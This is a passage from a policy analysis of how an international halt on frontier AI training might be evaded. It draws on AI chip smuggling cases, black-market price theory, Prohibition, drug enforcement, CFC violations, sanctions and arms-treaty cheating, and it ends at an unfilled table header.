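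Very little of the premium covers the cost of moving the chips. Grunewald and Aird's central estimates imply that smugglers could break even by charging between 3% and 25% more than the legal price, depending on how they bought the chips. The rest of the premium reflects scarcity, risk and profit. Higher prices are good evidence that the 2026 crackdown made chips harder to get, although demand was also rising. They also increase the reward for any smuggler who can still supply chips. There is no estimate yet of how many chips were smuggled in 2026.

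A premium of this size would price out many companies but not a large government. At six times the legal price, the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $6 billion instead of $1 billion. Algorithmic progress could also offset a sixfold premium, in about 20 months at the rate of threefold a year or six years at the rate of 1.35-fold a year.

### Allegations, proof and delay

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has found that either happened as alleged.

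The larger case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, on charges of organising a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the case does not name Supermicro itself. The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that allegedly went to the Southeast Asian company, and prosecutors allege that most of these were diverted to China. They give an explicit figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers arrived.

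The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company at the centre of December's congressional hearings. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI uses the missing 50,000 as its upper bound for the number that went to China, and zero as its lower bound. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

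Smaller cases have firmer evidence. A plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China through a company called Hao Global, but this is less than 1% of the alleged total. The estimate of 660,000 therefore depends mainly on untested allegations and an assumed detection rate. The other allegations may still be true, since courts work slowly and prosecutors can charge only the people they can find.

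Nvidia denied for years that smuggling was a problem, and in 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had no evidence of any diversion. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He gave no figure for its scale and maintained that Nvidia had followed the law.

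The testimony also gives some idea of how long it can take to act on suspicion. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, according to NPR, but Nvidia did not stop selling to the company until June 2025. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang said Nvidia stopped because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors look at some boxes in its data centres.

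Such delays would matter a great deal in a halt. In Gan's model, the honest country has 12 months to respond at the start of a pause and less than six after two years. The Supermicro arrest came about ten months after the shipments the indictment describes. In another case, prosecutors accuse three people of trying to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. A supplier's compliance checks stopped that order, but the arrests came 29 months later. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on such cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years. Officials can act before they make an arrest, and BIS had put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's customer long before the indictment. Even so, a system that mostly finds diverted chips after they arrive gives weak protection against a breakout.

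The assumed detection rate is therefore too optimistic. Gan's game requires a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time, whereas Epoch AI's 25% is the share of diverted computing power that is ever detected. The two figures measure different things, but Epoch AI's is lower even though it includes late discoveries. A long-running scheme is, however, more likely to be discovered eventually, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier shipments.

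### A larger enforcement effort

The US was spending little on enforcement when the smuggling began. Grunewald and Aird found in 2023 that BIS's budget, adjusted for inflation, had hardly grown since 2018. In 2025, CNAS found that BIS was spending about $55 million a year on export enforcement, while the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit.

| | BIS budget | Change from 2025 |
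|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $191 million | |
| White House request for 2026 | $313 million | +64% |
| White House request for 2027 | $450 million | +136% |

Gerut reports that Congress approved an extra $44 million, much less than the increase requested for 2026. The 2027 request includes 1,077 posts and would double the workforce for export controls. Even if Congress grants it in full, the budget will have grown less than 2.4-fold in two years, while smuggled computing power tripled in one. The comparison is rough, because a single good investigation can stop a very large flow of smuggled chips.

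Prosecutions and fines have also increased. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Most of that money had little to do with smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, accounted for $252 million, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million. Law enforcement stopped some AI chips from leaving the country, including 50 H200s and ten supercomputers in a Florida case. Prosecutors say the defendants had already sent 400 A100s to China.

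Investigators could work faster if chips reported their location. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require some way to verify the location of exported chips, and CNAS recommended location-reporting software the next month. The chip industry's trade association called the idea potentially infeasible in March 2026. But representatives of Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

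Nvidia has since built such software, called Fleet Intelligence. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. The Chip Security Act is now one of three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Another of the three would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

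*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blogger's reading of the March draft, notes that the bill would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking, and would not require those inspections to be random. Inspection-game models predict that non-random inspections would work poorly. The department would also have a year to impose the requirement, which would apply only to chips exported or transferred after that. It would therefore do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China.

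Chip tracking was arriving about four years after the first controls, and after most of the estimated smuggling. Political and commercial obstacles caused the delay at least as much as technical ones. If a halt began without tracking, the largest losses of chips would probably come in the first years, and those chips would stay useful for a long time.

### How much of the growth was due to time

The record from 2023 to 2025 fits the prediction that evasion grows as controls age. The number of smuggled chips rose from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. But the supply of chips, the demand for AI and the rules themselves all changed in those years, and two annual estimates with wide, overlapping intervals are not enough to separate the causes. The 2023 figure also predates most of the investigative reporting that later estimates rely on, so some of the jump in 2024 may reflect better information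 rather than more smuggling.

Some of the causes would also operate in a halt. Smugglers build up contacts and experience, and prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme grew over time. Trades that support smuggling also develop. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled systems and argues that this makes them a bad investment, but GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent workshops in China that salvage parts from broken chips and modify banned ones. Repairs like these would extend the life of hidden chips.

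Grunewald and Aird's main reason for expecting smuggling to grow applies only partly to a halt. Under the export controls, the gap widened because chips kept improving outside China. If a halt froze chip design and production everywhere, there would be no better chips to smuggle. Better algorithms could still make each hidden chip more valuable, which could increase demand.

Chinese law is a bigger difference. Selling these chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI, so dealers can advertise openly and their customers risk no punishment. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips in a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. If both governments enforced a halt, police could arrest buyers and dealers as well as exporters, and a company would risk its whole business by installing the chips. Smuggling at the scale of 2025 would be much harder. Any smuggling that continued would also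 be harder to measure, because journalists and researchers, who now count dealers and listings, would find fewer of them.

None of that would help if the Chinese or American government were the buyer. A government secretly breaking the agreement could protect its suppliers from its own police, and foreign investigators would again have to work from outside the country. Smuggling under the export controls is a fairly good guide to that case, but a poor guide to smuggling by companies when both governments want to stop it.

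Epoch AI's median estimate amounts to about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The same share of the roughly 20 million frontier chips now in existence would be about 600,000 chips. Closing the factories would end new production, but smugglers could still take chips from declared data centres. A halt would need a much lower leakage rate than the export controls have achieved, and would have to keep it low every year, because stolen chips accumulate.

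## What past prohibitions show about lasting black markets

Four years of chip smuggling is too short a record to show how a black market changes over time, but older bans have longer records. The United States prohibited alcohol for almost 14 years and has enforced bans on cocaine and heroin for decades, and an international treaty has phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Economists have also worked out how enforcement affects the price of an illegal good, and their formula gives a rough idea of how much enforcement a halt would need as chips became more valuable to cheaters.

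### How risk sets the price of an illegal good

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, treat punishment as a cost of doing business. A smuggler who loses some goods on the way has to send more than the buyer receives. If p is the chance that inspectors catch an item, the odds of being caught are θ = p / (1 − p), and the smuggler loses θ items for each one that arrives. The price then has to cover the cost of supplying 1 + θ items and the penalties on θ of them:

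P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Here c is the legal cost of production, A is the cost of avoiding detection, and F is the penalty per item, with prison time converted into money. Avoidance costs include those of using slower production methods and of doing without courts to enforce contracts.

The formula assumes many competing sellers with the same costs, so profits average zero. When penalties rise, smugglers spend more on avoiding capture, which makes them harder to catch and offsets some of the penalties' effect.

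An earlier theory, from Reuter and Kleiman's "Risks and Prices" (1986), adds the dangers of the trade. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, compare drug dealers to miners and deep-sea divers, who earn more than other workers because their jobs are dangerous. In their breakdown of the US retail price of cocaine in 1990, 24% compensated sellers for the risk of prison and 33% for the risk of violence. Seizures of drugs and other assets accounted for 8% to 11%, and the drug's wholesale price in Colombia for 1%.

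The theory works best where sellers face serious punishment. *A budding science of illegal markets* (Caulkins, 2026) reports the views of 17 experts on nine kinds of illegal market. They thought the theory explained the high prices of money laundering and human smuggling, but applied less to illegal fishing and wildlife trafficking, where suppliers run less risk of prison.

### The catch rate that would stop chip smuggling

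Rearranging the formula gives the chance of being caught above which smuggling loses money:

p = (P − c − A) / (P + F)

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and avoidance costs nothing. These numbers and the ones in both tables below are illustrative and don't come from any of the studies.

| Most a buyer will pay | Confiscation only | $30,000 penalty | $150,000 penalty | $300,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
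| $45,000 | 33% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| $90,000 | 67% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| $150,000 | 80% | 67% | 40% | 27% |

The highest price is five times the legal one, close to what some Chinese sellers were asking in November 2026. At that price, if the penalty equals the value of the chip, inspectors would have to catch two of every three smuggled chips to make smuggling unprofitable. A penalty of ten times the chip's value reduces this to about one in four. The penalty deters smuggling only if the smuggler can pay it or goes to prison, and only if the smuggler's own government is willing to impose it.

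The cost of avoiding detection matters most when the black-market premium is small. If secrecy adds $10,000 per chip, the catch rate needed to deter smuggling falls from 20% to 7% at a price of $45,000, but only from 67% to 61% at $150,000. Paperwork and tracking that make smuggling harder could deter buyers who will pay a little extra, but would do little to stop one who will pay five times the legal price.

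Buyers might also pay more per chip as a halt goes on, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need. A buyer willing to spend $1.44 billion on chips for one forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s at the start of the halt, and so could pay up to $45,000 for each. The next table keeps the buyer's budget and the $30,000 penalty fixed and uses the slow and middle rates of algorithmic progress from the earlier cost estimates.

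| Time since the halt began | Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed | Most the buyer can pay per chip | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 32,000 | $45,000 | 20% |
| 1 year | 1.35× | 23,700 | $61,000 | 34% |
| 1 year | 3× | 10,700 | $135,000 | 64% |
| 3 years | 1.35× | 13,000 | $111,000 | 57% |
| 3 years | 3× | 1,200 | $1.2 million | 95% |

Legislators could raise the penalty instead. To keep the needed catch rate at 20% after one year of threefold progress, they would have to raise it from $30,000 to about $390,000 per chip. Real penalties can fall far short of what is needed. *The policy construction of illegal markets* (Paoli and Reuter, 2026) cites an estimate that penalties for illegal fishing would have to rise 24-fold to make it unprofitable, even if inspectors detected 20% of it, which is far more than they do now.

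The second table shows the most a buyer could afford, so it is close to a worst case for inspectors. Competing smugglers might charge much less, and a buyer might value a run less as the halt went on. But under the table's assumptions, a catch rate that deters smuggling in the first year is too low by the second year, even at the slow rate.

### When enforcement increases spending

Higher prices discourage buyers, but total spending on the good can still rise. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1%. For small changes, Becker and colleagues show that:

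percentage change in spending ≈ (1 + ε) × percentage change in cost

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs vary widely but centre on about −0.5. If enforcement raises sellers' costs by 10%, purchases fall by about 5% and spending rises by about 5%. If the price doubled and the elasticity stayed at −0.5, purchases would fall by 29% and spending would rise by 41%. Because competing sellers earn no profit on average, the extra money pays for lost goods, penalties and avoidance. Sellers who escape capture earn more when penalties rise, because the price must also cover the losses of those who are caught.

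The alcohol trade during Prohibition may be an example of a lasting black market. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of prohibition, reports that Americans spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before it, although they drank less.

Nobody has measured how much demand for smuggled AI chips responds to price during a halt. Rising prices would drive away companies long before they drove away a rich government, so the remaining buyers would be less sensitive to price. Arrests and seizures could then raise prices enough to increase total spending on smuggled chips, even as the number of chips fell.

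Enforcement might still be worth its cost. If governments don't benefit from the good and demand has an elasticity of −0.5, Becker and colleagues conclude that a war on drugs makes sense only if the harm to society is more than twice the value of the drugs to users. Supporters of a halt believe that a forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, which would easily meet that test. People who think the danger is small could use the same formula to argue against enforcement.

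### Alcohol consumption fell sharply, then recovered

The US ban on alcohol, the best-known prohibition, lost much of its effect within a few years. Because nobody recorded how much Americans drank, researchers have to infer it from deaths, arrests and similar data. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimate that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. Consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban. The law was perhaps doing little to restrain drinking by those last years, although the Depression had also left people with less money to spend on alcohol.

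Other estimates put the effect lower. García-Jimeno (2011), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, used data from US cities and found that the supply of alcohol fell by about 35% at its lowest point, around three years into Prohibition, then rebounded quickly. Dills and Miron estimate that constitutional Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by drinking, by about 10% to 20%. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One explanation he offers is that prices may not have risen much because illegal suppliers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply.

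Part of the recovery came from a change of suppliers. Most legal producers left the business, and according to Becker and colleagues, their replacements were better at evading or bribing the police and courts. The change took time, which may help explain why the ban worked best at the start. By contrast, a halt would begin with experienced chip smugglers already in business.

Public support was also fading. García-Jimeno argues that Americans disagreed about whether drinking was wrong, but nearly all of them were at first very optimistic about how easily the government could enforce a ban. They became less optimistic as crime increased. He estimates that Prohibition raised the homicide rate by 15% to 20% on average, and by more where enforcement was stricter. Cities adjusted their policing as opinion changed, so enforcement could weaken while the constitutional ban was still in place.

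Something similar could happen in a halt, though probably not through violence. Voters would notice the cost of inspections and the products they could not buy, but not any catastrophe the halt had prevented. A government could then stay in the agreement while cutting its inspection budget. García-Jimeno's simulations suggest that realistic expectations at the start of Prohibition would have slowed the change in opinion, but also led communities to enforce the law less strictly.

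### Drug prices fell as punishment increased

US drug policy is a harder case for the theory. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost a quarter as much. Under the formula, a higher risk of prison should raise the price if nothing else changes.

Prohibition itself keeps drugs expensive. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, a delivery company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in value on the same journey. But increasing enforcement beyond roughly the US level of 1980 seems to have had only modest further effects on an established market. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, found little evidence that a greater risk of arrest, prison or seizure raised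 prices. The studies they reviewed were few and had serious flaws, so tougher enforcement may still raise prices.

Caulkins and Reuter suggest that economies of scale lowered the cost of selling cocaine, both wholesale and retail, as the international industry and the US crack market expanded. In Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor's *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, dealers' use of violence affects both their own costs and those of their rivals, which can keep enforcement from raising prices as textbooks predict.

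Suppliers also recover quickly from disruption. Paoli and Reuter cite a review of controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, which found that the resulting price increases rarely lasted a year. The experts in Caulkins's survey thought all nine markets adapted at least fairly quickly to new enforcement tactics. Larger seizures do not necessarily mean that enforcement is working. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* reports that methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023. Increased trafficking nevertheless pushed prices down.

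Although cocaine was cheap, the estimated number of chronic users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, as did the number of chronic heroin users. Caulkins and Reuter attribute the slow decline in demand to users ageing, dying and quitting, with fewer new users to replace them. A black market can therefore shrink over time even when enforcement fails to raise prices.

When enforcement starts may matter more than how severe it is. Caulkins and Reuter argue that a drug market can settle with either few users and high prices or many users and low prices. They give examples of enforcement that kept a market small, but none of enforcement that made a mass market small again. Pollack and Reuter agree that enforcement may work best against new markets, but point out that a market that never formed is hard to study. Both arguments support strict enforcement from the first day of a halt rather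 than a gradual build-up. Starting strictly could also be cheaper, since there would be fewer dealers and buyers to investigate.

### Illegal CFC production went unnoticed for years

The ban on CFC-11, a chemical that destroys ozone, is a more encouraging example. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, banned its production in 2010 (Science News). Countries had been reporting almost no new production since 2006 (EIA, *Major Climate Win*, 2021). But in 2018, scientists who measure the gas in the atmosphere announced that emissions had been rising. Emissions in 2014–2016 had reached about 59,000 tonnes a year, 25% above the 2002–2012 average, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, from the US atmospheric research agency NOAA. Researchers traced 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

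According to *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, by the US environmental group NRDC, the unexpected emissions began in 2012, and manufacturers probably used the CFC-11 to make insulation foam. The violation therefore lasted about six years before scientists exposed it.

After that it ended quickly. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that scientific studies and other investigations led the Chinese government to crack down on production. Global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) dates the fall in production to 2017–2018, so some of the decline may have started before the announcement.

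This was possible because outsiders could detect the violation without entering China and the Chinese government was willing to stop it. Air carries CFC-11 across borders, and scientists can identify the source region from samples taken elsewhere. A covert training run releases no gas that would identify it from abroad. The companies were also breaking their own government's rules, so we can learn little from this case about a state that itself cheats.

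Some of the harm will outlast the violation. Park and colleagues estimate that in 2019 eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 still to leak out than before 2013, which is more than twice the world's CFC-11 emissions in 2019. They still think the world has avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Taking six years to discover the violation was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly, but six years would be much too long in a halt, where Gan's response window starts at 12 months and shrinks.

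Monitoring also remains incomplete. The University of Bristol notes that eastern China's emissions do not fully account for the global total, and that treaty members are extending atmospheric measurements to more regions. Another banned use, of carbon tetrachloride as a solvent and cleaning agent, may be continuing. The treaty had phased out this use by 2010, but *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes of the chemical a year. These emissions don't prove a violation, because the treaty still allows factories to use the chemical as a raw material.

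### Legal substitutes reduce demand

Giving buyers a legal alternative can shrink a black market without catching more smugglers. Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2026), in *Illegal markets*, report that competition from newly legal markets has eliminated or greatly weakened some illegal ones, including sports betting in the United States and cannabis in Canada and Uruguay. In the chip example, if a substitute cut the most a buyer would pay from $90,000 to $45,000, the catch rate needed would fall from 50% to 20%.

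During a halt, the obvious substitute for a forbidden AI model would be legal access to an existing one. A company that could rent a capable model cheaply would have less reason to risk its business on a forbidden one. Demand might also become more sensitive to price over time, as companies reorganised their products around what was legal. Becker and colleagues mention a theory that predicts this pattern for addictive goods, where people change their habits slowly.

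Cigarettes suggest that a legal substitute rarely ends illegal trade. Kenkel and Phillips (2026), in *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*, estimate that about 10% of the cigarettes consumed worldwide are illegal, even though almost anyone can buy legal ones. Smugglers benefit from high taxes and from rules that remove features customers want. In a 2015 report, the US National Research Council asked why the American illegal market was not larger, given how easy and profitable smuggling is. Paoli and Reuter think moral norms are part of the reason. Norms could also restrain engineers and executives if they came to see forbidden AI training as shameful.

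Legal markets can also supply illegal ones. Paoli and Reuter note that legal factories make most of the cigarettes sold illegally. The more chips a halt allowed for running existing models, the more there would be to divert. Generous access to AI would reduce companies' demand for smuggled chips, but it would also require stricter monitoring of legal ones.

A government seeking a breakout would have no equivalent substitute. Its rivals could rent the same models.

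### How chips differ from drugs

AI chips should be easier to control at the source than drugs. Peasant farmers in many countries can grow coca or opium poppies, and Caulkins and Reuter observe that when one country suppresses production, others take over. So few factories can make AI chips that a smuggler who loses a source has no such replacement.

Seizures also cost chip smugglers more than they cost drug traffickers. A trafficker can replace a cocaine shipment lost in Colombia for about 1% of its retail value, so seizures near the source hardly affect the final price. A chip smuggler must pay close to the full legal price to replace a $30,000 product. Weight is a smaller obstacle to chip smuggling. Caulkins puts cocaine and opioids at about $20,000 a kilogram when they enter North America or Europe, and elephant ivory at $500 to $1,000. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms,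 so at $400,000 it is worth somewhat less than $4,000 a kilogram, which is less than cocaine but far more than most smuggled goods.

For AI chips, diamonds may be a better comparison than drugs. The Kimberley Process, which governments, the diamond industry and civil society groups launched in 2003, tracks rough stones from the mine through export and later sale to keep rebel groups from financing wars with them. Paoli and Reuter cite a review finding that the share of "conflict diamonds" in world trade fell from about 15% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the early 2000s. The end of wars in Angola and Sierra Leone probably caused some of this fall. Still, the system relied mainly on administrative tracking rather than arrests, and chips should be easier to track than stones because they have serial numbers and only a few companies could have made them.

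A halt would also have far fewer potential buyers to police than drug prohibition does. Americans make between two and five billion illegal drug purchases a year, according to an estimate cited by Paoli and Reuter, and police can investigate only a tiny fraction of them. Only a few governments and companies could use enough smuggled chips for a forbidden frontier training run, so inspectors could watch each of them closely. But the number of such buyers would grow as training became cheaper.

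A secret private AI laboratory would also have trouble operating in an ordinary black market. Caulkins finds that most illegal suppliers are small, avoid expensive equipment that police could seize and do little research. They can't enforce contracts in court, which makes it hard to share ownership or coordinate a large team. Frontier training requires expensive equipment, research, shared ownership and a large team. State protection removes most of these obstacles. Caulkins gives the example of the fleet that Russia uses to evade oil sanctions, which one news report valued at $10 billion. He treats state-backed markets as a separate class and doesn't analyze them, so the evidence from drug markets is weakest for state-backed cheats, who have the most resources.

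The fastest successes against illegal markets that Paoli and Reuter identify came from authoritarian governments. The Chinese Communists suppressed a huge opium trade after 1949, and by some estimates Afghan opium production has fallen by 90% since the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Democracies have more trouble because they must respect suspects' rights and weigh commercial interests. At the port of Antwerp, a main entry point for cocaine, inspectors checked less than 2.5% of containers as of 2021, partly because delays would drive business away. Chipmakers and cloud companies would put similar pressure on inspectors during a halt.

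A halt also has to meet a much stricter standard of success than Prohibition did. If Prohibition cut drinking by a third, that was a large benefit to public health, even though millions of people broke the law. A halt that stopped two-thirds of forbidden runs could still fail completely, because a single successful run could be enough for a breakout. If ten buyers each try once, and inspectors have an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

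This also changes whom inspectors should pursue. Becker and colleagues advise enforcing drug laws mainly against small, financially weak suppliers, because driving them out raises the price at the least cost to society. In a halt, the largest and best-organised smuggler would be the most dangerous, because one large order could supply a training run that hundreds of small sales could not.

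## How evasion of sanctions and arms treaties develops over the years

Sanctions and arms treaties are a better guide to how a government cheats than drug dealing or bootlegging, because they mainly involve governments and some have lasted for decades. Sanctions restrict goods, as a ban on AI chips would, and they are also a likely punishment for a country caught training a forbidden model. If sanctions lose force over time, both the restriction on chips and the punishment for cheating weaken.

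### Do sanctions wear off or sink in?

Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012), in *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, argue that sanctions work early or probably not at all. A country that specialises in a few exports suffers most on the day an embargo begins, because it has too much of what it sells and too little of what it buys. It then moves workers and capital into making the missing goods, and the damage shrinks. Giving in also becomes less attractive, because the country would have to pay to reorganise its economy a second time. In their account it complies only if:

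value of normal trade − cost of readjusting > value of life under sanctions + value of the forbidden activity

As the sanctioned country adapts, the left side falls and the right side rises. In one dataset, 55% of successful sanctions since 1945 worked within two years, while 77% of the failures lasted longer.

They tested the idea on Iran with annual data from 1961 to 2008, treating sanctions as a loss of oil income. They found that the loss affected the economy and the political system only in the first two to four years. The published version, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013), found that lost oil income pushed Iran towards democracy for two years, but away from it after six or seven. Neither version measures nuclear activity, which the sanctions were meant to stop, and the data end before the severe oil sanctions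 of 2012.

*Why do sanctions need time to work?* (van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, 1995) explains that a country under threat doesn't know whether its opponents will keep going, and that each round of punishment makes the threat more believable. This learning pushes the country towards compliance, but adjusting to the sanctions reduces the damage and makes it less likely to comply. Sanctions that fail at first can work later only if the effect of learning is stronger. The country will eventually comply if the damage it can never adjust away exceeds its gain from misbehaving.

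In the earlier edition of the data they used, more than half of the successes took two years or more, roughly the reverse of the later count. The durations are also unreliable. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk cite a finding that rounding made nearly one case in ten look at least four times as long as it was.

A country cut off from advanced chips would at first suffer heavy losses that it could not avoid by adjusting, because so few firms can make the chips. But van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk note that a country can adapt before any sanctions arrive, by stockpiling and changing what it produces. A long halt would give a government years to do this, so the threat of a trade embargo could lose much of its force before anyone had broken the agreement.

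### Hard cases last longest

*A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) pooled results from 37 studies and found that shorter sanctions succeed more often. It also found modest to substantial publication bias, and 84% of the estimates on duration come from editions of one dataset.

Even a solid link between short sanctions and success would not prove that sanctions weaken over time, because countries that are ready to give in do so early and the more stubborn ones remain. Suppose that 100 countries face sanctions, and that each year half of them have a constant 50% chance of giving in and the other half a constant 5% chance. In the first year, 27.5% give in. In the fifth year, only about 8% of those still holding out do so, although no country has become more stubborn.

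Studies of sanctions are prone to selection bias because some sanctions are considered or threatened but never imposed. Nooruddin (2002) argues in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* that earlier research looked only at sanctions that governments imposed, and finds that the decision to impose them is linked to their chance of success. In *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz describe a related view that sanctions work mainly as threats. On this view, a country that takes the threat seriously backs down before sanctions are imposed, so imposed sanctions are mostly cases in which the threat failed.

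The record of a halt would have a similar bias, but a reassuring one. If the governments most eager to cheat did so early and left, the remaining members would look more loyal every year even if none had changed its mind.

Many sanctions end without achieving their aim. GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions* covers almost 400 cases imposed between 1990 and 2018. Governments had lifted more than 74% of them by 2018, but fewer than a third of all cases ended in full compliance. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, which introduces the same dataset, finds that sanctions with clearly stated conditions for ending them tend to be shorter, while those with more investment in monitoring last longer. This may be because governments have more reason to pay for monitoring when they expect a long dispute, rather than because monitoring prolongs it.

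Trade data show less sign that sanctions weaken over time. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From imposition to lifting* that complete trade sanctions reduced trade between the countries involved by 58% on average, and the effect seems stronger after five years. The figure leaves out goods that arrive through other countries, so it doesn't show that evasion fell. The estimates for later years also depend on few episodes, with a single group of 14-year sanctions supplying 39% of the observations.

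A large share of trade survived even complete sanctions, and Kwon and colleagues suggest that exemptions and incomplete enforcement may explain this. Trade rebounded after sanctions of six years or less, but showed little sign of returning to its old level after longer ones. Businesses seem to reorganise permanently around a long ban, which gives some support to the hope that companies would do the same under a halt.

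### Russia found new suppliers within months

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union restricted exports of more than 2,000 categories of goods, and most other advanced economies adopted their own sanctions. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) tracks monthly exports through the end of 2023. Direct exports from the EU and Britain to Russia more than halved, but new supply routes appeared within two to four months.

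Much of the suspicious trade nominally went to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. Exports of restricted goods to these countries rose by 20% to 45% more than exports of other goods. About half of the abnormal trade never appeared in the three countries' import records. Still, the increase in restricted exports to them was only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia, though the share could be much higher for hundreds of products. China and Türkiye, which had not joined the sanctions, did more to replace the lost exports.

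In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, and in June it extended the restriction to industrial goods. The excess exports then began to fall, somewhat faster for dual-use goods. Chupilkin and colleagues think the growing threat of penalties against middlemen contributed. They also found less rerouting of products that depend heavily on trade finance, which suggests that banks can help enforce a ban. The decline may not have lasted everywhere. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* relays a report that flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose again in 2025.

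By 2026 Russia had come to depend mainly on China for the components that sanctioning governments most want to keep out of Russian weapons. KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) shows that China now accounts for about 75% of reported supply and that direct exports from the sanctioning countries have almost disappeared. The volume of these components that Russia imports fell steeply after the controls began.

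Russia has paid heavily for China's help in evading sanctions. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) cites a Bank of Finland study which found that the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Rising prices can make evasion look larger than it is. Fortune (2025) reports from the same study that the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia increased by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so each bearing cost about twice as much.

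According to the KSE Institute, the price Russia pays China for high-priority goods reached about four times what other customers pay in 2025, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, however, the premium stayed below 50% for most of the war and declined in 2025. Both figures can be right if Chinese goods normally cost far less than other countries' versions. The decline suggests that Russia is adapting, although weaker demand could have the same effect.

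Four years of sanctions have therefore made these goods scarcer and more expensive, but have not stopped the supply. Russia could adapt because China, a large industrial country, stayed outside the sanctions. If a halt included every chipmaking country, a cheat would have no such supplier, but if one of those countries left, other governments could find new suppliers within months.

### When treaty members cheated

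Arms treaties resemble a halt more closely than sanctions do, because their members promise to restrain themselves. Several of the best-known treaty violations began early and stayed hidden for years.

| Agreement and what it banned | When cheating began | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
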